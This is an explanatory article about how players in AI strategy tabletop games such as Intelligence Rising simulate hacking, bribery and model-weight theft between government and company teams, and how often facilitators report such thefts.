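# Espionage and model theft in AI strategy role-play games and tabletop exercises

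## What are AI strategy role-play games, and who plays them?

AI strategy role-play games are facilitated sessions in which people play governments, AI companies and sometimes an AI system, and act out several years of competition to build very advanced AI. Their moves include theft as well as ordinary policy, such as funding research or passing a law. In an example from Intelligence Rising, the best documented of these games, the team playing the Chinese government launches a secret cyber operation to get into the systems of Alphabet, Google's parent company, monitor its AI research and copy some of it. The players only describe the operation to the facilitator, who decides whether it succeeds, and the Alphabet team may not hear about it for several rounds.

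The example comes from Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* reports what three people who run the game saw in 43 sessions, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. It presents the example as an illustration of a recurring pattern, without tying it to a particular session. The article is the fullest published record of such games. The same three people wrote it and helped design the game, so it is an insider account.

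### The basic terms

An AI strategy role-play game is a tabletop exercise in which people take assigned roles and talk or play through a scenario, without real operations. The format descends from military wargames, which *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces to Prussia in the late 18th century. Early wargames had two armies fighting on a board. Later ones added diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations. Businesses, medical trainers and political scientists also adopted the method. *Rehearsing the Future*, a forum post in favour of such exercises, describes their spread to classrooms, nonprofits and startups as a good development.

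Tabletop exercises fall between two other wargaming formats in length. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, participants read a prompt, answer questions about it and explain their reasoning. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year or longer to plan. In a tabletop exercise, participants' choices affect what happens next, but the rules are usually simple enough for one person to run the game.

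The facilitator, also called the game master, runs the session, decides what each action achieves and narrates the result. Deciding whether an action succeeds is called adjudication, and a facilitator can do it by judgement, by dice or by both. A hack therefore works in play because the facilitator thought it plausible or set odds that the dice then met. How often players attempt a theft is evidence about the players, but their success rate is mostly evidence about how the facilitator understands computer security.

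An inject is an event that the designers, not the players, put into a scenario, such as a financial crash or a break-in that has already happened when the exercise opens. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising sometimes use injects, such as the surprise arrival of an outside startup or a scientific breakthrough that no team made. The Chinese operation against Alphabet was not an inject, because a team of players thought of it and chose it.

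Two kinds of asset come up repeatedly as targets for theft: model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can skip training, the most expensive step, but still needs chips to run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training AI that a rival could use. They are less immediately useful than weights because the thief still needs computing power and engineers to train a model with them, but they may remain useful for later models. Exfiltration means copying either kind of data out of its owner's systems without permission. The owner keeps the original, so nothing is visibly missing. In Intelligence Rising, the target is often described simply as a team's "AI R&D secrets", which Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat as the game's counterpart to model weights.

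### How Intelligence Rising developed

The game goes back to July 2017, when Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge tried an AI role-play with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Both institutes studied threats to humanity's long-term survival. According to CSER's page about the game, *Intelligence Rising*, this first attempt "did not end well".

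Avin then spent two years reworking the exercise with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. At this stage it was free-form, so players chose their own roles and could try anything they had the time and imagination for. The facilitator decided the outcome, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. By early 2020 the three had tested the game at more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants. In one Cambridge session, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Their story ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income, and a Chinese city on Mars awaiting its first 10,000 citizens. Someone had also built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability, and sources in the story put their confidence in its safety at between 25% and 75%.

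Avin and colleagues list espionage among the ways players obtained information and intellectual property, along with acquisitions and collaborations, and among the topics that arose in at least one free-form scenario. They give no count, and they concede that the free-form sessions varied so much that patterns were hard to see.

To give the game more structure, a larger group met at the Oxford institute in September 2019 for a five-day design workshop and produced the first full tabletop version. It had fixed teams, a limited number of actions per turn, numerical scores for each team's resources, and a "technology tree", a chart showing which AI advances a team must make before attempting others. A second workshop followed in February 2020. The pandemic forced the designers online, and in April 2020 they began testing a version that ran mainly on Google Slides and Discord. It had a simpler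 technology tree and, for the first time, formal conditions for winning and losing. In-person play resumed in 2022, with participants using the same digital materials on laptops and phones.

The core rules of this online version barely changed over the 43 sessions in the facilitators' study, so those sessions are at least roughly comparable with one another. The facilitators left out games with a newer feature, a "policy tree" of options for governing AI, which they introduced in 2023. In 2024 the individual contributors transferred the game's materials and intellectual property to Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity. (CSER dates the charity itself to 2022.)

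### A typical session

The four teams represent the United States, China and two companies. The companies were originally Alphabet and the Chinese firm Tencent, and have also included Microsoft and Baidu. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, the companies could be firms such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a larger group could add another company. The forum post *AGI Development Role Playing Game* describes a player's adaptation, based on a session of Intelligence Rising, that adds a team for the AI alignment community, the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

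Outside conferences, a session usually has 8 to 12 players in teams of two or three. It lasts about four hours, sometimes five. A shorter version takes about three, but Gruetzemacher told Axios that he and his colleagues had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game and "it just doesn't work".

Each round represents two years, and a session often covers ten to fourteen years. Players first confer within their team and bargain with other teams. Each team then commits to its actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves all the actions together and describes the new state of the world. A team gets only two policy actions per round, but they are open-ended. A government might subsidise chip factories, court a foreign company's researchers, negotiate a treaty or order a hack, and it may keep some of its actions secret. Separately, each team decides which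 AI projects its researchers will work on.

Because each team has only two actions, attempting theft means giving up something else. If the Chinese team uses one action on breaking into Alphabet, it has one left for everything else it might want to do in two years.

The most advanced level in the game's technology tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI (RTAI). It can be either AGI, which in the game means a single agent that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a set of services that together could do much the same work without being one agent. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players, says that a team wins by developing RTAI safely, or by gaining and holding a large lead in one of its scores. Everyone loses if a team develops RTAI without adequate safety measures, or if global stability falls to zero. A team that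 has fallen behind in research therefore has an obvious reason to find out what the leader has and, at least in theory, a reason to care whether it gets the leader's safety work too.

### Who the players are

Of the 43 sessions, five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, a movement whose members tend to take AI risk seriously. Those were large, with 20 to 60 participants who did not know one another beforehand. Existing groups arranged the other 38 for their own members:

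- university courses (7)
- think tanks and other non-governmental organisations (7)
- non-academic training courses (6)
- student groups (6)
- AI companies (4)
- academic groups (3)
- insurance companies (2)
- others (3)

Clients paid for 22 of the 43 sessions. Of all the sessions, 21 were in the United Kingdom, seven were in the United States and eight were entirely remote. The rest were in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore.

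Most groups knew more about AI than the general public does. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or AI governance. In another 15, more than half were training to do so, and 14 more included at least a couple of such people. That leaves at most four games without any such players.

The list names no governments, though the "others" may include one. In 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to a Washington audience, especially members of the Trump administration. So when "China" steals from "Alphabet" in Intelligence Rising, the player ordering the theft is probably an AI professional or a student, most often in Britain, who is guessing at what Beijing would do. The guess may be well informed, but it should not be taken as the view of a Chinese official or of anyone who has run an intelligence operation.

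### Three designs

Exercises about AI competition differ in where the theft comes from, and this determines what an observer can learn from them.

Intelligence Rising is a competitive game in which players decide for themselves whether to steal. If the Chinese team hacks Alphabet, that choice reveals something about how its players see their position. But the briefing slides list hacking other players as an option, and players who have just read that they have a hacking score will presumably think of using it. The free-form games offer a partial check, because players turned to espionage in those games without having such a score. Without a count, though, it is hard to say how much the later rules added to the espionage.

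The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, uses an open role-play in which someone also plays the AI and may have their own plans. Players in human roles can still decide to steal the AI, so the exercise can also show whether they do.

RAND, the American policy research organisation, has run discussion exercises in which officials respond to an inject, in this case a theft or act of sabotage that the designers scripted. These exercises closely resemble decision games, in which participants' choices often need no adjudication because they do not affect how the scenario unfolds. The exercises can show what officials notice, what worries them and which responses they choose, and officials' answers to those questions are more informative than students'. Because no participant decides whether to attack, the exercises cannot show whether anyone would have chosen to.

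Only Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's role-play can show whether players choose to steal AI secrets, so the number of exercises in which secrets are stolen doesn't measure how tempting theft is.

It is harder to know whether people's choices in a game predict what they would do in real life. Avin and colleagues point to experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when the researchers simply asked them to imagine being in another party's position. When participants took on the roles and dealt with one another, their group decisions matched the real ones far more often. This is a decent reason to prefer a played-out AI race to one person's speculation about it. However, those researchers could check their participants' decisions against real ones, and nobody can do that for a race to RTAI.

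In the early free-form games, facilitators asked players for actions that were realistic but not overly cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. Some of the bolder moves in those sessions were therefore unlikely by design. Intelligence Rising has remained primarily a teaching tool, so a session that gives players a vivid experience largely serves its purpose, whether or not a real government would have made the same moves.

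## How do players hack, recruit insiders and steal models?

When a team in Intelligence Rising uses one of its two policy actions to steal from a rival, the facilitator decides which of the team's scores apply, and a dice roll usually determines whether the theft works. Players don't need to know much about computer security or explain how the hackers get in. Responses to cyber attacks often come up in play, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that the game's focus on strategy leaves no room to explore them in detail.

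### A theft in the course of one round

Suppose the Chinese team has fallen behind Alphabet and wants to know what Alphabet's researchers are doing. The round begins with negotiation, when the Chinese players can talk to anyone but usually spend most of their time with the players running Tencent. Facilitators present the two as separate teams and don't tell them to cooperate, yet the players tend to sit at the same table and plan their actions together. The Chinese players may also spend a few minutes assuring Alphabet of their good intentions.

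Players have little time to plan. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the briefing slides for players, allows about 30 minutes per round. In the first round, teams have ten minutes to get into character, agree on a strategy and choose their actions. They may therefore spend only a few minutes planning an intelligence operation that takes two years in the story.

Each team then commits to its two policy actions. A team can keep an action secret by disclosing it only to the facilitator, who resolves it in private. According to the slides, at least one of the two actions must be public, so a team can attempt at most one secret action in each of the game's four to six rounds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention the option of secrecy but not this limit, so facilitators may not have enforced it in every session.

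In *AGI Development Role Playing Game*, the player's adaptation, each group can give the game makers one private action and then present up to two public ones. Spying doesn't use up any of a group's public actions, so players have less reason to hold back than in Intelligence Rising.

The Chinese team must also assign all its researchers to projects, and it can keep this allocation secret too. Whether theft is worth attempting depends a lot on whether research is hidden. Other teams can start building on a breakthrough as soon as Alphabet publishes it, but if Alphabet hides it, they have to find out that it exists and then get hold of it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when research is secret, a team's chance of winning often depends on whether it succeeds at hacking or at defending against it. Avin and colleagues built the structured game partly to explore what leads players to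 hide a project and how others respond when they suspect one.

Because the facilitator resolves all the actions together, Alphabet can't notice the break-in and respond to it within the same round. Its only protection is its existing cyber power and any defensive action it chose. The facilitator narrates the public results to everyone and tells the Chinese team privately how its operation went. The published rules include no fixed test for whether the victim notices, so the facilitator presumably decides this too.

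In the early free-form games, a debrief at the end revealed anything still hidden. A team could learn only then that a rival had been reading its research for years.

### Scores and the technology tree

Each team has four scores, which the facilitator uses to resolve policy actions and which those actions can also change:

- **Hard power** is military strength, for use against other teams.
- **Soft power** is influence. A team can use it to shape public opinion, attract researchers, steer world events or develop legislation.
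- **Cyber power** is a team's score for hacking and for defending against hacking.
- **Budget** is money, which a team can spend on hiring or on raising its other scores.

Using a single score for attack and defence is a big simplification. In reality, a country's intelligence agencies can have excellent hackers while its companies protect their networks badly. In the game, a team that builds up cyber power to protect its research automatically becomes a more dangerous attacker. Rivals who hear about the build-up can't tell whether it is meant for attack or defence, and the team itself may not have decided.

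Teams can also accumulate cyber power to win the game. Under the rules in the briefing slides, a team wins if any one of its scores stays 3 higher than the next highest for a full round. A team can therefore invest in cyber power without planning to steal anything, and decide to steal later.

Teams can also raise their scores through the technology tree. In the online version, one lane of the tree covers AI that handles language and models the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. Both lanes have four levels, and RTAI, the AI that teams race to build, is at the last. A team first researches a basic technology, which then unlocks products and capabilities. In the example on the slides, developing a "General Language Model" adds 1 to a team's talent, the game's measure of research capacity. On the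 same level, a product called "Prompt Continuation" adds 1 to the budget, and a capability called "Automated Propaganda" adds 1 to soft power.

Two capabilities on the tree relate directly to theft. Automated vulnerability discovery is AI that finds exploitable flaws in software, and an autonomous cyber weapon is AI that can carry out an attack by itself. The published material doesn't give the size of their bonuses, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that teams gain more and more cyber power from research as the game goes on. Progress in AI therefore makes a team better at stealing AI, but researchers who work on a cyber weapon are not working on the next level of the tree.

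### Hacking to copy research

The facilitators give an illustrative example of each main kind of espionage, such as the Chinese government's operation against Alphabet. In that operation, the Chinese team uses a single action to monitor Alphabet and copy some of its research. By monitoring, the team learns which projects Alphabet is pursuing and how close it is to RTAI, neither of which it can otherwise learn if Alphabet has hidden its allocation. This would be useful even without the copying, because the team would have a better idea of how much time it had when deciding whether to race, negotiate or attack.

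The published rules set no fixed reward for successfully stealing research. A facilitator could let the thief build on the stolen technology immediately, or could decide that the thief's researchers need another round to understand it. Either ruling is defensible, but the choice would change the game considerably.

The rules also do little to distinguish model weights from algorithmic secrets, or to make thieves obtain the chips they would need in reality to use either. In the standard game, the talent score combines researchers, data and computing power, so a team with many researchers and few chips can probably use whatever it steals unless the facilitator raises the issue. The designers eventually created a separate mechanism for computing power at a participant's request.

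Governments use cyber power for espionage more than companies do, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as common among both. They don't explain the difference. Players may associate spying with states, and companies may have less to gain from stealing research because they lead in it for most of the game.

### Hacking to sabotage research

Teams also hack to damage a rival's research, including in the early rounds. In the facilitators' most detailed example, from later in the game, China and Tencent learn through published research or earlier spying that Alphabet is pursuing RTAI. They then launch a joint cyber operation to stop the project or position themselves to steal the technology.

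A team that has broken into Alphabet's systems can copy files or corrupt them, so it makes sense to combine the two aims. But copying suits a team that has time to use the research. If Alphabet is one round from RTAI and the Chinese team is three rounds behind, stolen notes may not be enough, and stopping Alphabet may look like the better option.

Sabotage should also be easier to notice, because the victim's project fails. But projects in this game can fail without sabotage, so a team may not know whether sabotage or bad luck was the cause. In the early structured version that Avin and colleagues describe, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it put on a project, and the dice determined whether the project succeeded.

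### Bribing employees

Players use older methods of espionage alongside hacking, to obtain secrets and to sabotage research. In the facilitators' example, the Chinese government bribes Chinese nationals who work at Western AI companies to disclose secret research.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues associate traditional espionage with soft power and hard power scores, whereas hacking depends on the cyber power score. A company that has put all its resources into cyber defence may therefore have done nothing to protect itself from its own staff, which seems realistic.

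The published rules have no score for employee vetting or loyalty, so the facilitator has to decide how well a target can resist a bribe. One option is to treat bribery like nationalisation. When the US government team tries to take over a company, facilitators may require an opposed soft power check, in which the company's resistance represents its legal challenges. For bribery, the company's soft power would represent its employees' loyalty, but none of the published examples shows this.

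The example isn't evidence of who is likely to leak. It assumes that a Chinese operation would look for employees by nationality. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that many players are much less comfortable portraying Chinese actors than Western ones. They add that it isn't clear whether the more confident portrayals are more accurate.

### Joint operations against a secret project

A government can also attack with a company's help. In the facilitators' example, the US government, assisted by Microsoft, conducts a cyber operation against Tencent's secret project to develop and deploy RTAI.

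The US team must know about the project before attacking it, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how the team found out. The obvious answer is earlier monitoring, which would mean the team used at least one action on monitoring before using another to attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also don't specify what Microsoft's assistance adds to the roll, though presumably it contributes some of the company's cyber power.

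Such partnerships are easier for China to arrange because the Chinese government and company teams usually behave like a single team. American companies also tend to side with their government, but they often want something in return, such as favourable regulation. The US government team may spend the early rounds persuading them to join a common strategy, while the Chinese players have often planned together from the start of the game.

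A government can make the partnership permanent by nationalising the company. In one of the facilitators' examples, China nationalises Baidu and gains enough cyber power to have a decisive advantage. An American attempt usually has to pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or legal challenges from the company. The US bloc therefore finds it harder to combine its strength in this way and more often settles for a public-private partnership.

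### Pooled defence and the dice

Teams that expect an attack can use an action to pool their cyber power. AI companies and governments do this to protect research they think a rival wants. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that an attack can succeed even when pooling has made the two sides equal, because the result depends on the dice.

According to the briefing slides, the facilitator resolves actions with several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. One die succeeds a third of the time, and three dice produce at least one success about 70% of the time. The full rules are unpublished, and the slides omit how many dice a team rolls, how many successes it needs and how the defender's score affects the result.

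An invented rule can show how pooling might work. Suppose each side rolls a ten-sided die and adds its cyber power, the higher total wins, and the defender wins ties. If the attacker has a cyber power of 7 and the defender has 4, the attacker fails only when the defender rolls at least 3 higher than the attacker. That happens in 28 of the 100 equally likely combinations of rolls (7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1), and the attacker wins the other 72.

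Now suppose an ally raises the defence to 7. The attacker needs the higher roll. The two dice match in 10 of the 100 combinations, and the defender wins those ties. The attacker wins half of the other 90, so its chance is 45%.

| Defender's cyber power | Attacker with 7 wins one roll | Attacker with 7 wins at least one of two rolls |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 92% |
| 7 | 45% | 70% |
| 10 | 21% | 38% |

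Pooling helps the defender under this rule, but when scores are equal, the defender has only slightly better than even odds of stopping a single attempt. If the attacker tries again in the next round, at least one of the two attempts will probably succeed. If pooling lasts only one round, the allies also have to commit resources to it again.

These odds come entirely from the invented rule. A larger die, for example, would make a lead in cyber power matter less.

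In the real game, the attacker wins without stealing anything if its cyber power of 7 stays 3 points higher than every other team's for a full round.

### Public promises and secret actions

Secret actions also let teams say one thing and do another. In the facilitators' example, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to do research that advances the most capable AI until all the safety research is complete. It then continues the research in secret.

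A team signs the treaty publicly, but the forbidden research is part of its separate allocation of researchers, which it can hide. Microsoft can therefore break its promise without using a policy action, and it still has its secret action available, perhaps to check whether the other signatories are cheating too.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a wider pattern in which players use underhanded tactics in private, present themselves as honest in public, and criticise other teams for unethical behaviour. Companies in the US bloc hide actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies do. The facilitators attribute this to Chinese companies' readiness to support the state. The seating could also account for part of the difference, because a Tencent player who has planned every round at the same table as the Chinese government has few opportunities to deceive it.

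Some secret work has a government's approval. American technology companies often object to developing autonomous weapons, but in many games they do the research in exchange for favours from the US team and keep it secret from everyone else.

Facilitators can use an optional rule for treaties called a defection check. Once the parties have agreed, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will comply or try to defect, and indicates how easy defection would be. Defection is harder if the parties put more effort into verification, for example by working out inspections during the negotiation.

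The facilitators say that players rarely prioritize auditing the companies pursuing RTAI. Without inspections, a team that suspects a treaty partner of cheating has to take its word or spy on it. Hacking can then be a way to check compliance as well as to steal, although the hacked team would have trouble telling which was intended.

Teams also neglect ordinary security. In the preprint of their study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that thefts of AI secrets often happened through secret actions and frequently surprised players late in the game. These players had not secured their systems and only then learned that their earlier successes might have been for nothing.

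### Legal ways to get the same thing

Players can also benefit from a rival's work without stealing it. In the free-form games that Avin and colleagues describe, players made acquisitions and negotiated to share data, funding, researchers and hardware.

Hiring is the closest legal substitute. Companies in Intelligence Rising often use their actions to recruit researchers or poach them from competitors. The facilitators' examples include Alphabet opening research centres in Europe and Africa, and Tencent funding university scholarships and recruiting through its popular video games. Governments also recruit, for example when the US team offers more visas to AI researchers. Teams can do all of this publicly, without using up their one secret action per round.

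Unlike theft, hiring a rival's researchers lowers the rival's talent score. Suppose Alphabet has six units of talent and Tencent has four. If Tencent copies Alphabet's research, Alphabet keeps its six units and can work at the same speed. If Tencent hires away one unit of Alphabet's talent, both companies have five. Under the early rule of one die per unit of talent, Alphabet then rolls one die fewer on its projects each round, and Tencent rolls one more, until Alphabet hires the researchers back.

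Hiring doesn't give a player any particular secret, at least in the published rules. The rules treat talent as research capacity and don't record where researchers used to work. Recruitment and espionage are harder to separate at a real AI company, because researchers remember what they did in their last job, and poaching them can transfer algorithmic secrets even if nobody copies a file.

### From the early rounds to the endgame

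In the early rounds, teams use cyber power mainly to steal intellectual property and sabotage research. Over the next several rounds, they can build up more of it through policy actions, new capabilities on the technology tree and sometimes nationalisation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that a build-up of hard power is inevitably public, whereas teams can often build cyber power through private actions. Many of their players also seemed to think that hacking a rival broke fewer norms than using military force. Cyber power is therefore attractive to a team that wants to prepare for a confrontation without provoking one.

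By the endgame (the last rounds, when at least one team is close to RTAI), teams may differ widely in cyber power, and a successful theft can change who is ahead. The facilitators say it is "surprisingly common" at this stage for one bloc to lead in cyber power while the other leads in AI research. This may be partly a result of the rules. A team well behind on the technology tree has to catch up one level at a time while its opponents keep moving. If it puts its actions into cyber power instead, it may be able to steal what they have built.

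The legal alternatives also become less useful as time runs out. Researchers hired in the second round contribute to every project until the end of the game, while those hired in the last round contribute to one at most, and it may still fail because of a bad dice roll. A stolen system could be useful immediately, if the facilitator allows it.

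## How often does theft happen in these games?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who facilitate Intelligence Rising, call the exfiltration of model weights or the theft of algorithmic secrets "one of the most common things seen in all games", but they don't give a figure.

This could mean that all 43 sessions included a theft, or that theft was among the most common events across the sessions, in which case some sessions may have had none. It is also unclear whether "common" refers to the number of thefts or the number of sessions with a theft. If ten sessions had four thefts each and the other 33 had none, the average would be almost one theft per session, even though most groups never saw one.

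The sentence comes from the part of the article about how the facilitators' views had changed. The wording is milder in their list of recurring features of the game. The table compares their description of theft with how often they say other things happened.

| Event in Intelligence Rising | How often, according to the facilitators |
|---|---|
| Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets | "one of the most common things seen in all games" |
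| Cyber espionage by governments | In broad use, and more common than by companies |
| Cyber espionage by companies | Also common |
| Runner-up attacks the leader to stop it reaching RTAI | "In quite a few games" |
| A decisive lead in cyber power ends the game before RTAI | Not frequent |
| China seizes Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for computing power | Around a third of the most recent games |
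| A team delays deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

The facilitators could evidently estimate how often some events happened, such as the seizure of Taiwan's factories, but they didn't do so for theft. The appendix to their article lists each session's date, facilitators, client type and location, and whether the client paid, but not what happened in play.

### Where the claim comes from

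The claim is based on the facilitators' memories, supported by notes on some of the sessions. The project encouraged facilitators to complete a form after each game, and they completed it for 17 of the 43 games (40%). On the form they described the key events of the early, middle, late and final stages and ranked the presence of eleven themes, including espionage and cyber operations, military actions or threats, agreements, and competition for researchers. Facilitators had also written a report for the client for about a quarter of the sessions.

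Alexander Saeri, the article's fourth author, organised the study but ran none of the games. He gave each facilitator a document containing the forms from their own sessions. Each facilitator then separately listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how running the game had changed the facilitator's views. None of the questions covered how often anything happened.

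The three then met on Miro, an online whiteboard. They grouped the virtual sticky notes containing their answers, named the groups, and added further observations as they talked.

This is a sensible way to find out what three experienced people noticed. Because they wrote their lists before the discussion, they were less likely to influence one another. But the procedure can't produce a rate. If all three wrote "espionage", their notes would be grouped together whether each had seen it in five sessions or fifteen.

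Avin ran 20 of the 43 sessions, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15. Thirty-three sessions had only one facilitator, and only one had all three. A statement about "all games" therefore combines three people's memories of mostly different sessions, the earliest held four years before they submitted the article in September 2024. The facilitators discussed their games regularly over those years and acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. They would probably also remember a theft that overturned the last round more easily than a failed hack in the second.

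The 17 forms could provide a partial count, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not publish the rankings. Even with the rankings, the overall rate would be uncertain because the forms cover only 17 of the 43 sessions. If 12 forms recorded a theft, for example, the overall rate could be anywhere from 28% (12 of 43), if none of the other 26 sessions had one, to 88% (38 of 43), if all of them did. The theme on the form is also broader than theft, since a cyber attack on a power grid would presumably count too.

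The facilitators' impression still deserves some weight. Players had to tell the facilitators about their secret actions, including operations that most other players didn't know about. The facilitators also watched almost 200 hours of play, and it would be odd for all three to endorse this description if they had seen theft in only a handful of sessions. It is reasonable to assume that most sessions included at least one attempt, but any more precise estimate would be a guess.

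### Evidence from before and after the 43 games

The evidence from the earlier free-form games is much weaker. Avin and colleagues list espionage, along with religion and social robots, among 21 topics that came up in at least one scenario. They had run more than 30 events, so espionage could have occurred in anywhere from about 3% of the games to all of them.

They had also run a small number of games with the first structured rules. From these they describe six early patterns, such as players' tendency to keep pursuing more advanced AI even when earlier advances had proved risky. Espionage isn't one of the six, and they mention it only in passing, saying that players sometimes forgave hostile acts such as espionage, sabotage, poaching and tariffs when a common threat appeared.

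Theft is much more prominent in the later article. One possible explanation is a change in the rules, since the online version added formal conditions for winning. Another is that the players changed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that participants arrived knowing more about AI risk as the years went by, and that this knowledge tended to focus play on race dynamics and coordination problems. The facilitators may also have become more alert to theft. When they describe it as common, they cite a 2024 report on securing model weights, which came out years after their first sessions. The published evidence can't separate these explanations, and a single description of all 43 games would hide any rise in the rate between 2020 and 2024.

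The study doesn't cover every session. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now owns the game, reports about 50 sessions overall in its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024), with more than 20 in the 18 months to April 2024. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list only 14 for the same 18 months. Some of the missing sessions probably used the policy tree of governance options, since the study excluded those games. Newer facilitators may have run others. The total has presumably grown, since the game was still the charity's main activity according to the Charity Commission's register entry, *Technology Strategy Roleplay*, which has accounts to April 2025.

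The policy tree could reduce theft, because a government team with a menu of regulations may find better uses for its actions than hacking. But the tree might also lead to more treaties, which would give teams more reason to spy on one another. The older sessions can't show which effect is larger.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also promised to evaluate the game's participants separately, using surveys and interviews. In its 2024 report, Technology Strategy Roleplay said it had not yet formally published the findings of its evaluations. A paper then in preparation covered how the game affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. Such a study could show whether people leave the game more worried about security, but it would be a poor way to count thefts, because players often don't find out about the thefts they failed to detect.

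### What would count as a theft?

Even with a record of every session, someone would have to decide what to count. In an invented session of five rounds, for example, the Chinese team uses one secret action against Alphabet in each of four rounds. In the first round, it gets into Alphabet's systems and finds out which projects the company is working on. In the second, it tries to copy a breakthrough but fails, and Alphabet notices. In the third, it succeeds without Alphabet noticing. In the last round, it corrupts Alphabet's RTAI project.

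| What an observer counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Hacking operations, out of all policy actions by the four teams | 4 of 40 |
| Attempts to copy research | 2 |
| Successful copies of research | 1 |
| Successful copies that Alphabet noticed | 0 |
| Copies of a working RTAI system | 0 |

How much theft occurred depends on what is counted. Hacking made up a tenth of all actions, and half of the attempts to copy research succeeded, but nobody stole an advanced AI system. Alphabet's players might remember one failed break-in and some bad luck at the end. Whether the first operation was theft depends on the definition, because the Chinese team learned something valuable but copied no research it could build on.

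Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe theft as common without making these distinctions. Elsewhere they count both sabotaging research and stealing intellectual property as espionage. A reader can't tell how many of the espionage operations were thefts, or how many thefts succeeded.

It is also impossible to tell how often players stole model weights in particular, because the game tracks research progress and the published rules have no separate item for weights. The facilitators call the stolen research secrets "analogues" of weights. If the Chinese team copies Alphabet's work on a language model, the facilitator could describe what was stolen as weights, a training method or research notes, and the effect on play could be the same.

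For this reason, the statement that players commonly stole "weights or algorithmic secrets" is partly a translation of game events into real AI security terms. That is fair enough for teaching. But the two kinds of theft are so hard to tell apart in the game that the statement would be little help to a company deciding whether to spend more on protecting its weights or on keeping its methods secret.

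### How repeated attempts add up

Theft can happen in most sessions even if each attempt is likely to fail. Suppose each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one success is about 83%. With ten attempts, it is about 97%.

| Attempts in a session | At least one success if each has a 10% chance | At least one success if each has a 30% chance |
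|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |

The briefing slides allow each team one secret action per round, so a team can make five theft attempts by hacking in every round of a five-round session. If a second team does the same, the session has ten attempts. Over 43 such sessions, only about one would pass without a theft, even with 70% of attempts failing.

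The calculation shows that theft can happen in almost every game even if most attempts fail, because a session can include several attempts and only one has to succeed. Someone who hears only that theft happened in almost every game might conclude that the defences are hopeless, when they may be stopping most attacks.

A five-round session covers ten years, so the 83% is the chance of at least one successful theft in a decade. If there is one attempt every two years, a 30% chance of success each time is equivalent to about 16% a year, which is arguably a more useful figure for comparing the game with real life.

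In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent. A company that notices a break-in may spend its next action on defence, and a successful attacker may learn where the target is weak. Facilitators also differ in how they resolve actions. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success in half of the sessions and 50% in the other half, the average would still be 30%. But five attempts would produce at least one theft in only 69% of sessions, because many of the successes would cluster in the easier half.

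### Which rules make theft more or less common?

Several features of Intelligence Rising encourage theft. A secret attempt uses up one policy action but doesn't slow the team's own research. The published rules include no fixed penalty for failure. If the facilitator decides that the victim noticed nothing, a team that fails can try again two years later with its reputation intact.

The cyber power score also prompts players to think of hacking, and many would want to use a score that grows as their research advances.

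The conditions for winning give teams another motive to steal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning players tend to treat one team's gain as another's loss even though the rules don't require it. A team that expects to lose if its rival reaches RTAI first has little reason not to steal from that rival.

The speed of AI progress in the game may affect how often theft happens as much as any of these rules. The designers made progress faster than their own median forecasts, partly so that players would experience very advanced AI in a familiar political world. Sessions therefore tend to reach the point where a rival has something extremely valuable to steal. With slower progress, more sessions might end before anyone had built anything worth the risk of stealing.

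The choice of teams probably also raises the rate of theft. In the early free-form games, the designers tried adding actors that neither had advanced AI research nor directly governed it, but these actors had few options and usually had little effect on the outcome. The standard game therefore has only four powerful teams, each with good reason to watch the others. A game with more teams might have less theft per team, because more of them would have no AI research to lose.

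Other rules also limit theft, mainly the rule that each team gets only two policy actions per round, or ten in five rounds. Teams have many other uses for these actions. Government teams must respond to "concerns", the game's term for harmful consequences of new AI products. The US team also faces an election every two rounds, decided by a dice roll that accounts for conditions such as unemployment. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the US team was often preoccupied with elections and could use its actions solely to help its party win, especially in the round before an election. The Chinese team faces no elections, which may leave it with more actions for espionage.

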